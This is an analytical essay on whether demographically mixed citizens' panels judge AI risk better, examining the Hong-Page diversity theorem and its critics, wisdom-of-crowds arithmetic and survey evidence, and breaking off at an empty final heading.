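# Does Demographic Inclusion Bring the Cognitive Diversity Needed to Judge AI Risk?

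## What is the argument from inclusion to better judgment of AI risk?

A lay panel is a group of citizens without specialist training who meet to judge a public question, usually after hearing from experts. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose most of the members by lottery (sortition). France held one on climate policy, and in 2026 several people wanted one on artificial intelligence (AI). In *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026), the University of Edinburgh announced recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore addressed the heads of AI companies by name with a plan for a worldwide consultation that would end in a global assembly. Such panels would judge AI risk, the harm that AI systems might do, from lost jobs to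 people losing control of the systems altogether.

Some advocates hold that a panel with a good mixture of genders, ethnic groups, ages and classes will judge these risks better than a uniform one. Spelled out, that is a chain of five claims:

1. The panel includes more demographic groups.
2. Its members therefore think differently from one another.
3. The differences bear on the question that the panel has to answer.
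4. Members voice the differences, and the group uses them.
5. The group's judgment improves.

Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold. Suppose the organisers secure the first, and each of the other four has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then only about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a conclusion can be doubtful even when each step towards it seems likely.

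### What "diversity" means

Demographic diversity means differences in gender, ethnicity, age, class and similar social categories. A group of pensioners and schoolchildren is demographically diverse even if they all think alike. The social scientist Scott Page, whose work supplies most of the vocabulary in this debate, calls it identity diversity.

Cognitive diversity means differences in how people represent a problem, sort its parts, search for solutions and predict outcomes. Shalizi's *The Logic of Diversity* uses the pricing of buildings as an example. Suppose one valuer looks only at a house's location and size, and so puts the same price on a new house and a crumbling one of the same size next door. Another valuer also notices age and allows for repairs.

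Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, uses the example of a cook fixing a bland soup to explain two parts of cognitive diversity, perspectives and heuristics. The cook reaches for the cumin, notices the curry in the next jar and uses that instead. If the rack were arranged by colour, the next jar might be cinnamon. The arrangement of the rack is a perspective, a way of representing the possibilities that determines which ones look close together. Trying the neighbouring jar is a heuristic, a rule for moving from one candidate answer to another. Heuristics also include rules for reaching a judgment from limited information, such as picking the busier of two restaurants.

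Value diversity, a separate matter, means differences in what people want or in how much risk they accept. Shalizi asks whether a police department should aim to catch criminals, deter them, reduce the harm from crime, or get its chief reappointed. Two residents could agree on every fact about crime in their town and still disagree about the answer.

### The chain at work, and where it breaks

Landemore (2012) makes the argument most fully in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*. She builds on a theorem by Page and the economist Lu Hong that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem solvers. She concludes that more inclusive assemblies should make smarter decisions.

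Landemore's main example is a bridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers kept attacking people walking home after dark. Residents met with police and city officials. The police parked a car near the spot in the evenings, but the muggings then happened when the car was away. Somebody suggested lighting the bridge, but a city technician said a high-voltage system underneath made electric lights difficult. Somebody else asked about solar lamps. Regulations allowed them, but the city accountant said they cost at least $5,000 each, which the city could not afford. Then a participant thought of using federal stimulus money. The city installed three lamps, and as of November 2010 Landemore had seen no report of another mugging there.

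The story shows the later links working: people brought different knowledge, it was relevant to the problem, they spoke up, and the plan improved. It is weak evidence for the second link, because Landemore credits differences in profession first, then age and life experience, and no one's gender or ethnicity affects the outcome. She also presents her argument as a priori and as holding only "all else equal", meaning that more inclusion doesn't add so much conflict over values, or so much time and trouble in communicating, that the gain disappears.

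The first link can fail because organisers control who is invited but not who accepts. Landemore notes that self-selection keeps real citizens' assemblies from being fully random. A panel can match the census on gender and age and still consist of people who are unusually willing to take part.

For a failure of the second link, Page imagines the technology company Cisco hiring African American engineers who all graduated from Berkeley and all attended the same summer internship. The company's workforce looks more varied, but its new engineers may think much like one another. (There is also an argument that does without this link: Peters, in *Hidden Figures*, discusses the view that noticing demographic diversity can help a group even where its members do not differ cognitively.)

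The third link fails when people think differently in ways that aren't relevant to the problem. In Page's example of a team trying to cut a car's fuel consumption, a member who thinks about the weight of the parts will probably have useful ideas, but one who thinks about their colour probably won't.

The fourth link faces a social problem. Page observes that people in a small minority within a group often feel compelled to represent their identity. He thinks the group performs worse when someone tries to think "as a woman", for example, instead of as herself. Shalizi adds that Hong and Page's model gives an idea of how well a group could do with the right organisation, but doesn't show how to find that organisation.

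A new idea may not improve the final judgment even if everyone hears it, because the idea may be bad. The residents of New Haven saw that lighting the bridge was a good idea as soon as somebody mentioned it. But a panel on AI risk may hear the right answer and have no way to tell it from the wrong ones.

### Four kinds of question about AI risk

Whether a difference between panel members matters depends on the question they are asked. "AI risk" covers several kinds of question, though people ask panels about it as if it were one. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides an assembly's possible tasks into stating values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. For the argument from inclusion, sorting questions by what would make an answer right is more useful.

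Some questions about AI risk are forecasts that events will resolve. *AI 2027*, an essay that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that runs until late 2027. By the start of 2028, anyone can compare the account with what happened. Forecasts like these can also be used to test whether a mixed panel is more accurate than a uniform one. Variety alone will not be enough to make a panel accurate. Page expects a car company's engineers to predict well which of two designs will last longer but to predict consumer fashions badly, because they have no reasonable models of fashion to combine.

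Other questions are technical and causal. Landemore reports that *The Economist* recently compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries, and that some models came out more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. There are right answers to why this happened and whether such a model would distort a summary of public opinion, though nobody may know them yet. Xiyue would not ask lay panels to answer one question of this sort, what caused a technical incident, because the diagnosis calls for speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. Page thinks that identity is less directly connected to how people think about scientific and technical problems than to how they think about public policy, where life experience often shapes what they see.

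Another question is whether the developers deserve trust, meaning whether they have the ability, integrity, and goodwill towards those affected that would make it reasonable to rely on them. Landemore's own plan raises this question. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should never be allowed to do, and she concedes that if one company's model wrote up the answers, the entire record would come from an interested party. That company might not faithfully report a public demand that would cost it money. A panel could look at past conduct. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried out a set of principles drawn from about 1,000 ordinary Americans. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution" for Claude that, by Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote with a few outside experts and no input from the wider public.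 That record is a matter of fact, but deciding how much it should count against the company's next promise takes judgment, and the answer won't become plain at some later date.

The last kind of question is how much risk is acceptable. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling for institutions to steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society". Even if everyone accepted the same estimates of the benefits and of the chance of disaster, they would still have to decide what chance of disaster is worth running for those benefits, and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to making these decisions. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* likewise says that experts know what is possible but the public has to work out what is desirable.

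### Where values matter without adding accuracy

A panel made up entirely of people who enjoy taking risks could estimate every probability correctly and still approve a risk that most of the population would refuse. Adding cautious members would change whose willingness to bear the risk counts in the decision, which is a good reason to add them when the question is whether a risk is acceptable. It would not improve the panel's estimates, which were already correct.

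Values can enter even earlier, in deciding what counts as a disaster. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the dominant approach to studying existential risk, the risk of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. It argues that this approach defines the risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, as measured by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics, which most people do not share. Roughly, these hold that we should maximise total welfare, use technology to surpass human limits, and give great weight to the far future, respectively. If this is right, two people could make identical forecasts and still disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe.

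Differing values can also make some tasks harder. Landemore says that differing goals would have harmed the search for a solution in New Haven, where everybody wanted a safer neighbourhood. Shalizi points out that people who approach problems differently also tend to disagree about which problems are worth solving. An organiser who recruits for cognitive diversity should therefore expect some value diversity too. This is welcome when the panel is deciding what risk to accept, but may be a hindrance when it is making a forecast.

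### Accuracy and fairness

All five links are part of the argument that inclusion makes judgments more accurate. A separate argument for inclusion rests on fairness and on legitimacy, meaning whether the people who must live under a decision have good reason to accept it. Shariff, in *Diversity for What?*, finds the same split in debates over university hiring, where writers distinguish instrumental rationales (diversity improves performance) from justice rationales (diversity corrects inequities).

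If a large trial found that mixed panels forecast no better than uniform ones, that would seriously weaken the accuracy case for inclusion but would not affect the fairness case. The fairness case depends on whether people who would bear a risk have a claim to a say in it, and on whether a few dozen people picked by lot can exercise that claim for the rest.

Advocates often make the ethical and epistemic cases for inclusion together. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* asks for "epistemic and ethical diversity" in one phrase. Landemore says that public input confers legitimacy and can also make an AI model better. For the second claim, she cites Anthropic's 2023 trial, in which the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased outputs in some areas than the standard one. The trial supports consulting the public, but it is hardly evidence that demographic inclusion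 leads to better judgment, because it compared principles from the public with principles from inside the company and did not isolate the effect of the contributors' demographic mix.

Failing to separate the fairness case for inclusion from the accuracy case can cause practical problems. Shariff describes hiring committees whose members all favour diversity, but for different reasons, and so end up at cross-purposes. The organisers of a panel could do the same. Those who want fairness would naturally try to match the population's demographics, while those who want accuracy should care more about whether the members think differently, which may not show up in the demographic figures.

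### A dispute over the second link

In February 2021, users of the Effective Altruism Forum had a sharp exchange over how far demographic categories can stand in for ways of thinking. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has long worried about AI. FJehn's *In diversity lies epistemic strength* (2021) argued that people's life experiences give them assumptions they cannot see, and that a varied community exposes more of these assumptions. Since nobody can measure variety of perspective directly, FJehn wrote, demographic diversity is "our best proxy" for it.

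The people who replied were unconvinced. Larks suggested asking people what they think about a range of subjects, and expected more variety from an economist, a biologist, a nurse, a poet, a police officer and a prostitute of the same race, age and sex than from a demographically mixed group of Harvard-educated lawyers. Habryka called demographic diversity "one of the worst proxies" and said its main advantage is that it is easy to enforce. Another post on the forum, *we are incredibly homogenous*, names diversity as one of the main predictors of a group's intelligence but doesn't use demographics as a proxy. It asks for different disciplines, professional training, political views, temperaments and life experiences.

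In *Diversity Paradoxes*, a review of Page's book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock also warned readers to be careful about applying Page's findings to disputes over identity in university hiring. He added that Page would have seen the costs of diversity more clearly if he had consulted a more diverse set of disciplines.

FJehn replied to Larks that whoever writes a questionnaire can ask only about differences they have already thought of, while the valuable challenge may come from a difference nobody thought to ask about. This point deserves more weight than it got, but it is a reason to distrust questionnaires and does not show that gender or ethnicity would do better. FJehn also cited research on gender diversity and company performance, which concerns the end of the chain and does not measure the second link. Larks and Habryka argued from examples and intuition. FJehn later clarified that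 a fruitful discussion also needs some shared values and some knowledge of the topic. That brings the two sides closer than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree on the empirical question of whether gender, ethnicity, age or class predicts anything about how people think once one knows their training and occupation.

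## What kind of diversity do the theorems require?

The theorem that Landemore builds on does not include gender, ethnicity, age or class, so it cannot settle the forum's dispute. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a problem solver only by its perspective and heuristics. They call differences in these "functional diversity", another name for cognitive diversity. The University of Michigan explained in a press release, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, that diversity in the study did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender or age.

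### A search around a ring

In the model, the possible answers to a problem are numbered points on a ring, and each point has a value that measures how good the answer is. An agent, which represents a person, is only an ordered list of step lengths.

Suppose an agent with the list (1, 4, 11) starts at point 194 on a ring of 200 points. It first looks one step ahead, at 195, and moves there if the value is higher. It does the same four steps ahead of wherever it then stands, then eleven, and then goes back to the start of the list. It stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

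Agents in a group take turns. One searches until it gets stuck, the next picks up from there, and they keep going round until nobody can find anything better. A group therefore stops only at a point where every member, working alone, would also get stuck. In terms of Page's cook, everyone in this version of the model has the same spice rack and they differ only in which jars they try. (Hong and Page report similar results from another experiment, in which the racks differed.)

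A ring of eight points is enough to show how this works:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The search starts at point 0. Agent A can take steps of 1 or 2. It moves to point 1, finds lower values at points 3 and 2, and stops at a value of 5. Agent B can only take steps of 3. (Hong and Page give all agents the same number of steps, but a shorter list keeps the example small.) B moves to point 3 and then to point 6. Its next step would take it round to point 1, which is worse, so it stops at a value of 6.

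If A starts and B takes over at point 1, B jumps to point 4 and reaches 9, the highest value on the ring. Neither could have reached that value alone from point 0. If B starts instead, A takes over at point 6 and moves to point 7, where the value is 7 and neither can improve on it. So the pair's result depends on who goes first.

Now suppose one copy of A is a man and another is a woman. They still stop at 5, because they have the same list of steps. If A and B are both women, they still reach 9, or 7 if B starts. Gender would affect these results only if the model had a rule connecting it with step lengths, and it has none.

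### What the simulation found

Hong and Page ran this kind of search on a ring of 2,000 points, giving each point a random value between 0 and 100. Every agent had three different steps of at most 12, which allows 1,320 different lists. They ranked the agents by their average score over all starting points, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten picked at random. They also tried groups of 20, and steps of up to 20, which allow 6,840 lists. These are the average group scores over 50 trials:

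| Group size | Longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The result is robust within the model. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the ten-agent comparison with groups of nine on 1,000 different rings, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. The margin was again about two points.

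In Hong and Page's simulation, agents picked at random are only slightly less able than the best ones. In the one run that they describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. A random group of people could easily include members who are much further behind the best.

The random group covers more step lengths. The mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation with steps of up to 20 and printed the lists for both kinds of group in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Her ten best agents have only 10 different step lengths among them, while the ten agents in her sample random group have 19 of the possible 20. Since a group stops only where none of its steps helps, the random group has far fewer places to get stuck.

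### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also offer a theorem to explain the simulation. It concerns a pool of agents that meets four conditions:

- **Ability:** no agent ever exchanges an answer for a worse one.
- **Difficulty:** no agent finds the best answer from every starting point.
- **Diversity:** at every point short of the best answer, at least one agent in the pool can find an improvement.
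- **A unique best agent:** one agent has a higher average score than any other.

All the agents must also score answers in the same way.

The theorem compares two groups of equal size. One consists of agents drawn at random from the pool. The other consists of the best agents from a larger random draw. The draws allow repeats, so both groups can contain several copies of the same agent. The theorem proves that, with probability one, there are sizes for the group and the larger draw at which the random group does better.

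A and B alone don't meet the diversity condition, because there is one point, point 7, where both get stuck. Suppose the pool also contains agent C, whose only step is 5. C gets stuck at point 0, where its step leads to a lower value, but from point 7 it moves to point 4, which has the value of 9. Averaged over all eight starting points, A scores 7.25, C scores 6.75 and B scores 6.5. The three together meet all the conditions.

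A large enough random group will almost certainly contain A, B and C, so it will reach 9 from any starting point. The larger draw will contain so many copies of A that the "best" group consists only of them. They all get stuck in the same places, so that group averages 7.25 however many members it has.

The 2,000-point simulation doesn't meet the diversity condition. Thompson points out that with steps of up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest lies within the next 20 points. The theorem therefore describes the simulation only loosely, and the simulation's results have to be judged separately.

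### Is the theorem trivial?

Hong and Page's theorem was false as published, because the formal version of its diversity condition required only that for each inferior answer, some agent would move away from it, not that the agent would move to a better one. Thompson gives a counterexample with four answers worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, in which agents can move between the two answers worth 2 without improving anything. Assuming that no two answers have the same value repairs the theorem.

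Her more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its conditions already guarantee that the whole pool will find the best answer and that the best agent sometimes won't. If copies of the best agent add nothing, the whole pool must beat any number of them. Her illustration uses six different agents and compares a random group of fifty with the fifty best from a draw of 10,000. An employer with six applicants can't hire fifty people from them, so the theorem doesn't help the employer decide which of the six to hire.

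Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further with a hard problem than one would. Real copies would presumably divide the work, or continue where another had run out of time.

In the ring example, the result depends on whether we allow copies. If we forbid them and pick the best two agents, we get A and C. The only sticking point they share is the best answer, so they reach 9 from every starting point. The other two possible pairs can both get stuck below 9. Choosing by ability now always leads to the best answer, so choosing at random can't do better.

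Hong and Page say that the group of identical agents is an artefact of the simplified version they prove, and that in a more general version the best agents are only similar. That is a fair reply, but the best agents have to be similar in a particular way, which is that they get stuck in the same places. We would have to study the best people in a given field to find out whether this is true of them.

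Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem", and thinks she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn has a point, because even a simple theorem can show which assumptions a conclusion needs. But this is a weaker defence of how Page used the result. Thompson quotes him as writing in 2007 that the claim was true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true, and as applying it to the choice of two hundred employees from thousands of candidates. Even if the theorem is correct, mathematics alone can't show whether those candidates meet its conditions.

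### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson also disputes that diversity explains the random group's success in the simulation. She built groups of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity. If diversity explained the success, these groups should have beaten the random ones, but every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have exploited for decades. She added that because the measure counts disagreements between lists, one could just as reasonably call it "hostility" and conclude that hostile teams do best.

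Kuehn rejects most of Thompson's critique but thinks her discussion of randomness is valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer disagrees with Thompson about randomness too in his 2019 reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, answer that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones.

Both findings can be true, because Hong and Page's measure of diversity is poor. It compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different. But agents with the same three step lengths get stuck at the same points, whatever order they try them in. A group of ten agents can get the highest possible diversity score while using only 10 of the 20 step lengths, whereas a random group of ten would use about 16 on average.

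Singer therefore seems to be right that diversity explains the result, as long as diversity means having steps the others lack. Drawing members at random is a convenient way to get this diversity when every list is equally common in the pool. If most of a population approached a problem in the same way, most of a random panel would too, which matters for Landemore's case for choosing members by lottery.

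### Who counts as the best?

Grim and colleagues think many readers are mistaken to conclude from the simulation that diverse groups beat experts, because its best agents are lucky rather than expert. On a ring with random values, the best agents are the ones whose steps happen to suit that ring. In one of their runs, steps 4 and 12 appeared in the lists of all nine top agents, but on the next two rings, neither appeared in any of the top lists. By contrast, we expect an expert on fuel economy who judged last year's cars well to do well on next year's.

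To model this kind of expertise, they made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Some agents then did well across different rings of the same smoothness, and groups of these experts typically outperformed more diverse groups. The result also depended on how group members worked together and how many search methods were available.

Nobody has shown which sort of ring AI risk resembles. If the people who judged earlier AI systems well go on to judge new ones well, a panel loses useful expertise by passing them over. If the new systems are so unfamiliar that past success is no guide, reputation is a poor reason to choose anyone, and Hong and Page's random ring is a better comparison.

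### Questions with two answers

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) shows that the theorem cannot apply to a choice between two options, so it would not cover a panel that decides only whether a company may release a model.

The diversity, ability and difficulty conditions can't all hold when there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The diversity condition requires some agent to be able to move from the wrong answer to the right one. The ability condition means that this agent never leaves the right answer. The agent therefore ends up at the right answer wherever it starts, but the difficulty condition rules out such an agent.

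Weymark's result means that the theorem doesn't support diversity in these cases, but diversity could still help for some other reason. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports simulations of agents choosing the better of two options from a few cues, in which either diversity or ability could matter more, depending on the conditions. The theorem fits panels better when they can invent options, as the residents of New Haven did when they went from parked police cars to solar lamps. A panel on AI could do something similar if it were free to propose conditions for a release.

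### Averaging people's estimates

When a panel has to estimate a number, advocates of diversity can turn to a different result. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

*squared error of the average estimate = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates*

The variance is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the group's average. Suppose three people estimate how many serious AI incidents a regulator will record next year. They say 40, 55 and 70, and the true number is 50. Their average, 55, is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual errors are 10, 5 and 20, and the average of their squares is 175. The estimates are 15, 0 and 15 away from the group's average, so the variance is 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 gives 25, the squared error of the group's average.

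The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any numbers, including ones that people pick by rolling dice. Each person's error is their difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. If we square these sums and take the mean, the cross terms cancel, because the differences from the average add up to zero.

It's tempting to read it as a promise that more variance will mean less error. That would be right if the average individual error stayed the same, but a new member usually changes both. Here is what happens when a fourth person joins the group:

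| Estimates | Average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 55, 70 | 55 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 40, 55, 70, 35 | 50 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 0 |
| 40, 55, 70, 95 | 65 | 637.5 | 412.5 | 225 |

The newcomer who says 95 adds far more variety than the one who says 35, but makes the average three times as wrong as before. The one who says 35 improves the average because their error offsets the others' tendency to guess too high. The identity holds in all three rows, so an organiser can't use it to choose which newcomer to invite.

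*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) describes two crowds whose averages are equally accurate. In the first, the individual errors are 12, −14 and 3, with a variance of about 116. In the second, they are 0, −2 and 1, with a variance of about 1.6. Most people would rather consult the second crowd, since each of its members is nearly right.

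They also found that a trained crowd was less varied but much more accurate than an untrained one. In the first experiment, participants saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and guessed how many there were. In the second, new participants first did 12 practice rounds with feedback. The estimated variance between different people's guesses was about three-quarters lower than in the first experiment, and the error that would remain however many guesses were averaged was over 90% lower.

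Higher variance can even be a sign that the average is less accurate. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, examined 3,053 surveys of economists' judgments about the US economy and found support for a model in which the error in the average increases with disagreement. A plausible reason is that when the evidence is hard to read, people's estimates vary more and their average is further from the truth. This is consistent with the identity, because the individual errors grow faster than the variance.

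According to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely than not to be right and the voters' errors are independent. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all 101 follow the same expert, who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Later versions of the theorem allow some dependence between voters, but adding voters helps less when their errors are strongly correlated. A panel of people from many ethnic groups is therefore little more reliable than a single voter if they all rely on the same misleading briefing.

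### What survives the criticism

Mayo-Wilson observes that Hong and Page's results show at least one way of modelling problem solving in which a diverse group is likely to beat a group of the best individuals. It therefore isn't a conceptual truth that every team should be chosen like a relay team, by picking the strongest members. Thompson's criticisms don't refute this modest conclusion, but they do defeat the stronger claim that mathematics has shown diversity to matter more than ability in general. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another attempt to replicate the models, likewise concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

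The ring example also shows which differences are worth having, since C is valuable to A and B because it can improve on the answer where both of them get stuck. Romaniega concludes that the theorem needs someone more able at the points where others fail, not "diversity" as such. I think the choice of word matters less than what it implies for recruiting.

When a panel is stuck, a member who seems much like the others can have the one step they lack, even if a member who is very unlike them has nothing to add.

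Hong and Page write that the claim that race, geography, gender or age may influence perspectives and heuristics "has much to recommend it", but they say the same about experience, training and preferences, and they measure none of these. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, worse communication and less mutual trust, all of which their model leaves out. They suggest that firms might want people who represent problems in similar ways and differ only in how they search for solutions, because such people would understand one another more easily.

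An organiser who uses the theorem to justify recruiting by age or ethnicity therefore needs separate evidence that people of different ages or ethnicities tend to get stuck in different places on the panel's question.

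## How well do demographic categories predict how people think?

Landemore lists gender and ethnicity among the causes of cognitive diversity, along with genes, culture and life experience, and warns that people easily mistake these causes for cognitive diversity itself. She calls cognitive diversity "likely correlated" with gender, ethnic and economic diversity but does not say how strongly. The strength matters because gender and ethnicity could be real causes but so weak that recruiting by them would add almost no cognitive diversity.

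### How experience could shape thinking

Page told Henry Farrell in an interview about his book *The Diversity Bonus* that people have different "cognitive toolboxes" and different knowledge. He said that on many tasks identity diversity correlates with cognitive diversity, and that when it does, it can improve a group's results.

On Page's account, people acquire different tools partly by having different experiences. He compares this to bagging, a technique in machine learning in which engineers train several algorithms on different sets of data and combine their answers. The algorithms have seen different examples, so they tend to make different mistakes. In the same way, a woman who walks home over the New Haven bridge every night has data on it that a man who always drives does not. (A man who walks home has much of the same data, which is a warning about using gender as the proxy.)

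Engineers who use bagging decide what data each algorithm receives, whereas an organiser who invites six women and six men to a panel can only hope that they have learned different things from their lives about the panel's question. The claim to test is therefore that recruiting across social categories brings in different ways of judging a question when social position gives people different experience of it.

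Page accepts that the condition can fail. He told Farrell that an organisation that fills places for each identity group and ignores how people think will not usually perform better. He thinks conference organisers who want to avoid an all-male panel should ask what perspectives, knowledge and tools the panel needs for its purpose, instead of looking for the "best woman".

In *Unworldly Diversity*, a hostile review of Page's 2007 book *The Difference*, Nieli objects that Page never established a link between demographic and cognitive diversity. By Nieli's account, Page's research avoided race and gender for years, until people at his talks, especially businesspeople, told him that useful differences in thinking went together with a mixed staff. Nieli replies that companies and universities may say this for public relations, or because they fear regulators and protests. Like the critics on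 the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks skin colour and sex are poor proxies for how people think.

Nieli is right that an executive's impression is not a measurement, but he doesn't measure the correlation between demographics and thinking either. Most of the research he cites is about whether members of mixed groups get along, communicate and stay in their jobs, and people can quarrel whether or not they think differently. Measuring the correlation requires asking people from different groups the same questions and comparing their answers.

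### When two groups guess the same number

Landemore gives an example of a social difference that clearly affects judgment. People in Chicago tend to overestimate the size of Milwaukee, a smaller city, while people from cities smaller than Milwaukee tend to underestimate it, because both start from the city they know. Their average guesses fall on opposite sides of the true figure, which is known as bracketing, so some of the error can cancel out in a crowd that includes both groups.

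Suppose we now ask the same people about New York, which is larger than Chicago. If they start from their own cities again, both groups will guess too low, and the people from the smaller cities will guess lowest. Adding them to a crowd of Chicagoans would make the crowd's average less accurate. The people think the same way as before, but their guesses no longer fall on both sides of the right answer.

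Some arithmetic shows how much a difference between groups matters. Suppose people in two groups, A and B, guess independently, and individual errors have the same spread (standard deviation) within each group. We measure errors in units of this spread, so it equals 1, and call a group's average error its bias.

If a crowd consists of *n* people from group A, they all share A's bias, *b*A, and averaging can't remove it. Their individual deviations from the group's average do partly cancel, and the mean of *n* independent deviations has a variance of 1/*n*. The crowd's expected squared error is therefore:

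*b*A² + 1/*n*

In a half-and-half crowd, the bias is the average of the two groups' biases, so the expected squared error is:

((*b*A + *b*B)/2)² + 1/*n*

The average for the two one-group crowds is (*b*A² + *b*B²)/2 + 1/*n*. Subtracting the mixed crowd's error from this leaves (*b*A − *b*B)²/4. Since the spread is 1, the gap between the biases is the standardised difference, *d*, and the gain from mixing is *d*²/4. These are the expected squared errors for crowds of ten:

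| Bias of A | Bias of B | Crowd from A | Crowd from B | Mixed crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The difference between the groups is four times as large in the second row as in the first, and the gain is sixteen times as large. In the first row, the organiser could get almost the same benefit by adding an eleventh person from the same group. In the second row, adding more people from A could never bring the error below 0.16, because they would all share A's bias.

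In the third row, the groups are as far apart as in the first, so mixing again lowers the error by 0.01 compared with the average one-group crowd. But both groups guess too high, and the mixed crowd does worse than A alone. An organiser who doesn't know which group is better would still do slightly better by mixing them than by picking one at random, which gives an expected error of 0.36.

Even this advantage depends on squaring the errors. Suppose that, leaving aside chance, a crowd from one group guesses 4 too high and a crowd from the other guesses 6 too high. On average they miss by 5, and an evenly mixed crowd also misses by 5. If we measure accuracy by plain distance from the truth, mixing two groups that err on the same side is no more accurate, on average, than using one group alone.

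Even with bracketing, the mixed crowd can do worse than the better group. If A's bias is −0.1 and B's is +0.5, the mixed crowd's bias is +0.2, twice the size of A's. The mixed crowd beats both groups only if their biases point in opposite directions and the larger is less than three times the size of the smaller.

### Tests with real groups

The psychologists de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used simulations and surveys to investigate when mixing social groups helps. De Oliveira and Nisbett give three conditions that are necessary for a small mixed crowd to outperform a uniform one:

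- Social identity predicts people's judgments.
- Its effect on them is at least moderate in size.
- The groups' average estimates bracket the truth.

Psychologists conventionally call a standardised difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate. If two groups have equal and opposite biases, the formula above implies that mixing them in a crowd of eight reduces squared error by about 7% at a difference of 0.2 and by about a third at 0.5.

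Participants in the study completed nine judgment tasks, according to the University of Michigan's press release, *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018). The tasks included predicting the points scored in a football game between rivals and the votes for presidential candidates, and estimating opinions on political statements and ratings of two dozen books. The researchers defined social diversity to include interests, religion and background as well as gender and race. They formed socially uniform or mixed crowds of eight randomly selected participants and averaged each crowd's answers.

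Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate than homogeneous ones, but typically by a very small margin. Across seven survey studies, de Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgments rarely met their three conditions.

In some of the comparisons, identity had a good chance of affecting people's predictions. Fans of each team predicted the football score, and liberals and conservatives predicted how candidates would do. These groups had a stake in the answer, which men and women, or the young and the old, usually don't have when they estimate a quantity. Since party and team loyalty made so little difference, broader categories probably wouldn't make much more on similar questions.

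The result applies less directly to a panel that has to invent solutions. The researchers averaged participants' estimates, and two people can reach the same estimate by different methods. So the study could have missed the differences in heuristics that matter in Hong and Page's model. Nisbett also cautioned that the findings don't rule out correlations between some social factors and some kinds of judgment. Finding out how much groups differ on AI risk requires surveys about AI.

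In a student thesis, Baars tested more directly whether mixing social categories makes people's judgments less alike, using estimates from 162 participants. Judgments in samples that were diverse in one demographic characteristic were not significantly less correlated than those in uniform samples. This agrees with de Oliveira and Nisbett's result, although a study of this size can't rule out a small effect, and several characteristics in combination might predict more than any one alone.

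### What people expect of mixed crowds

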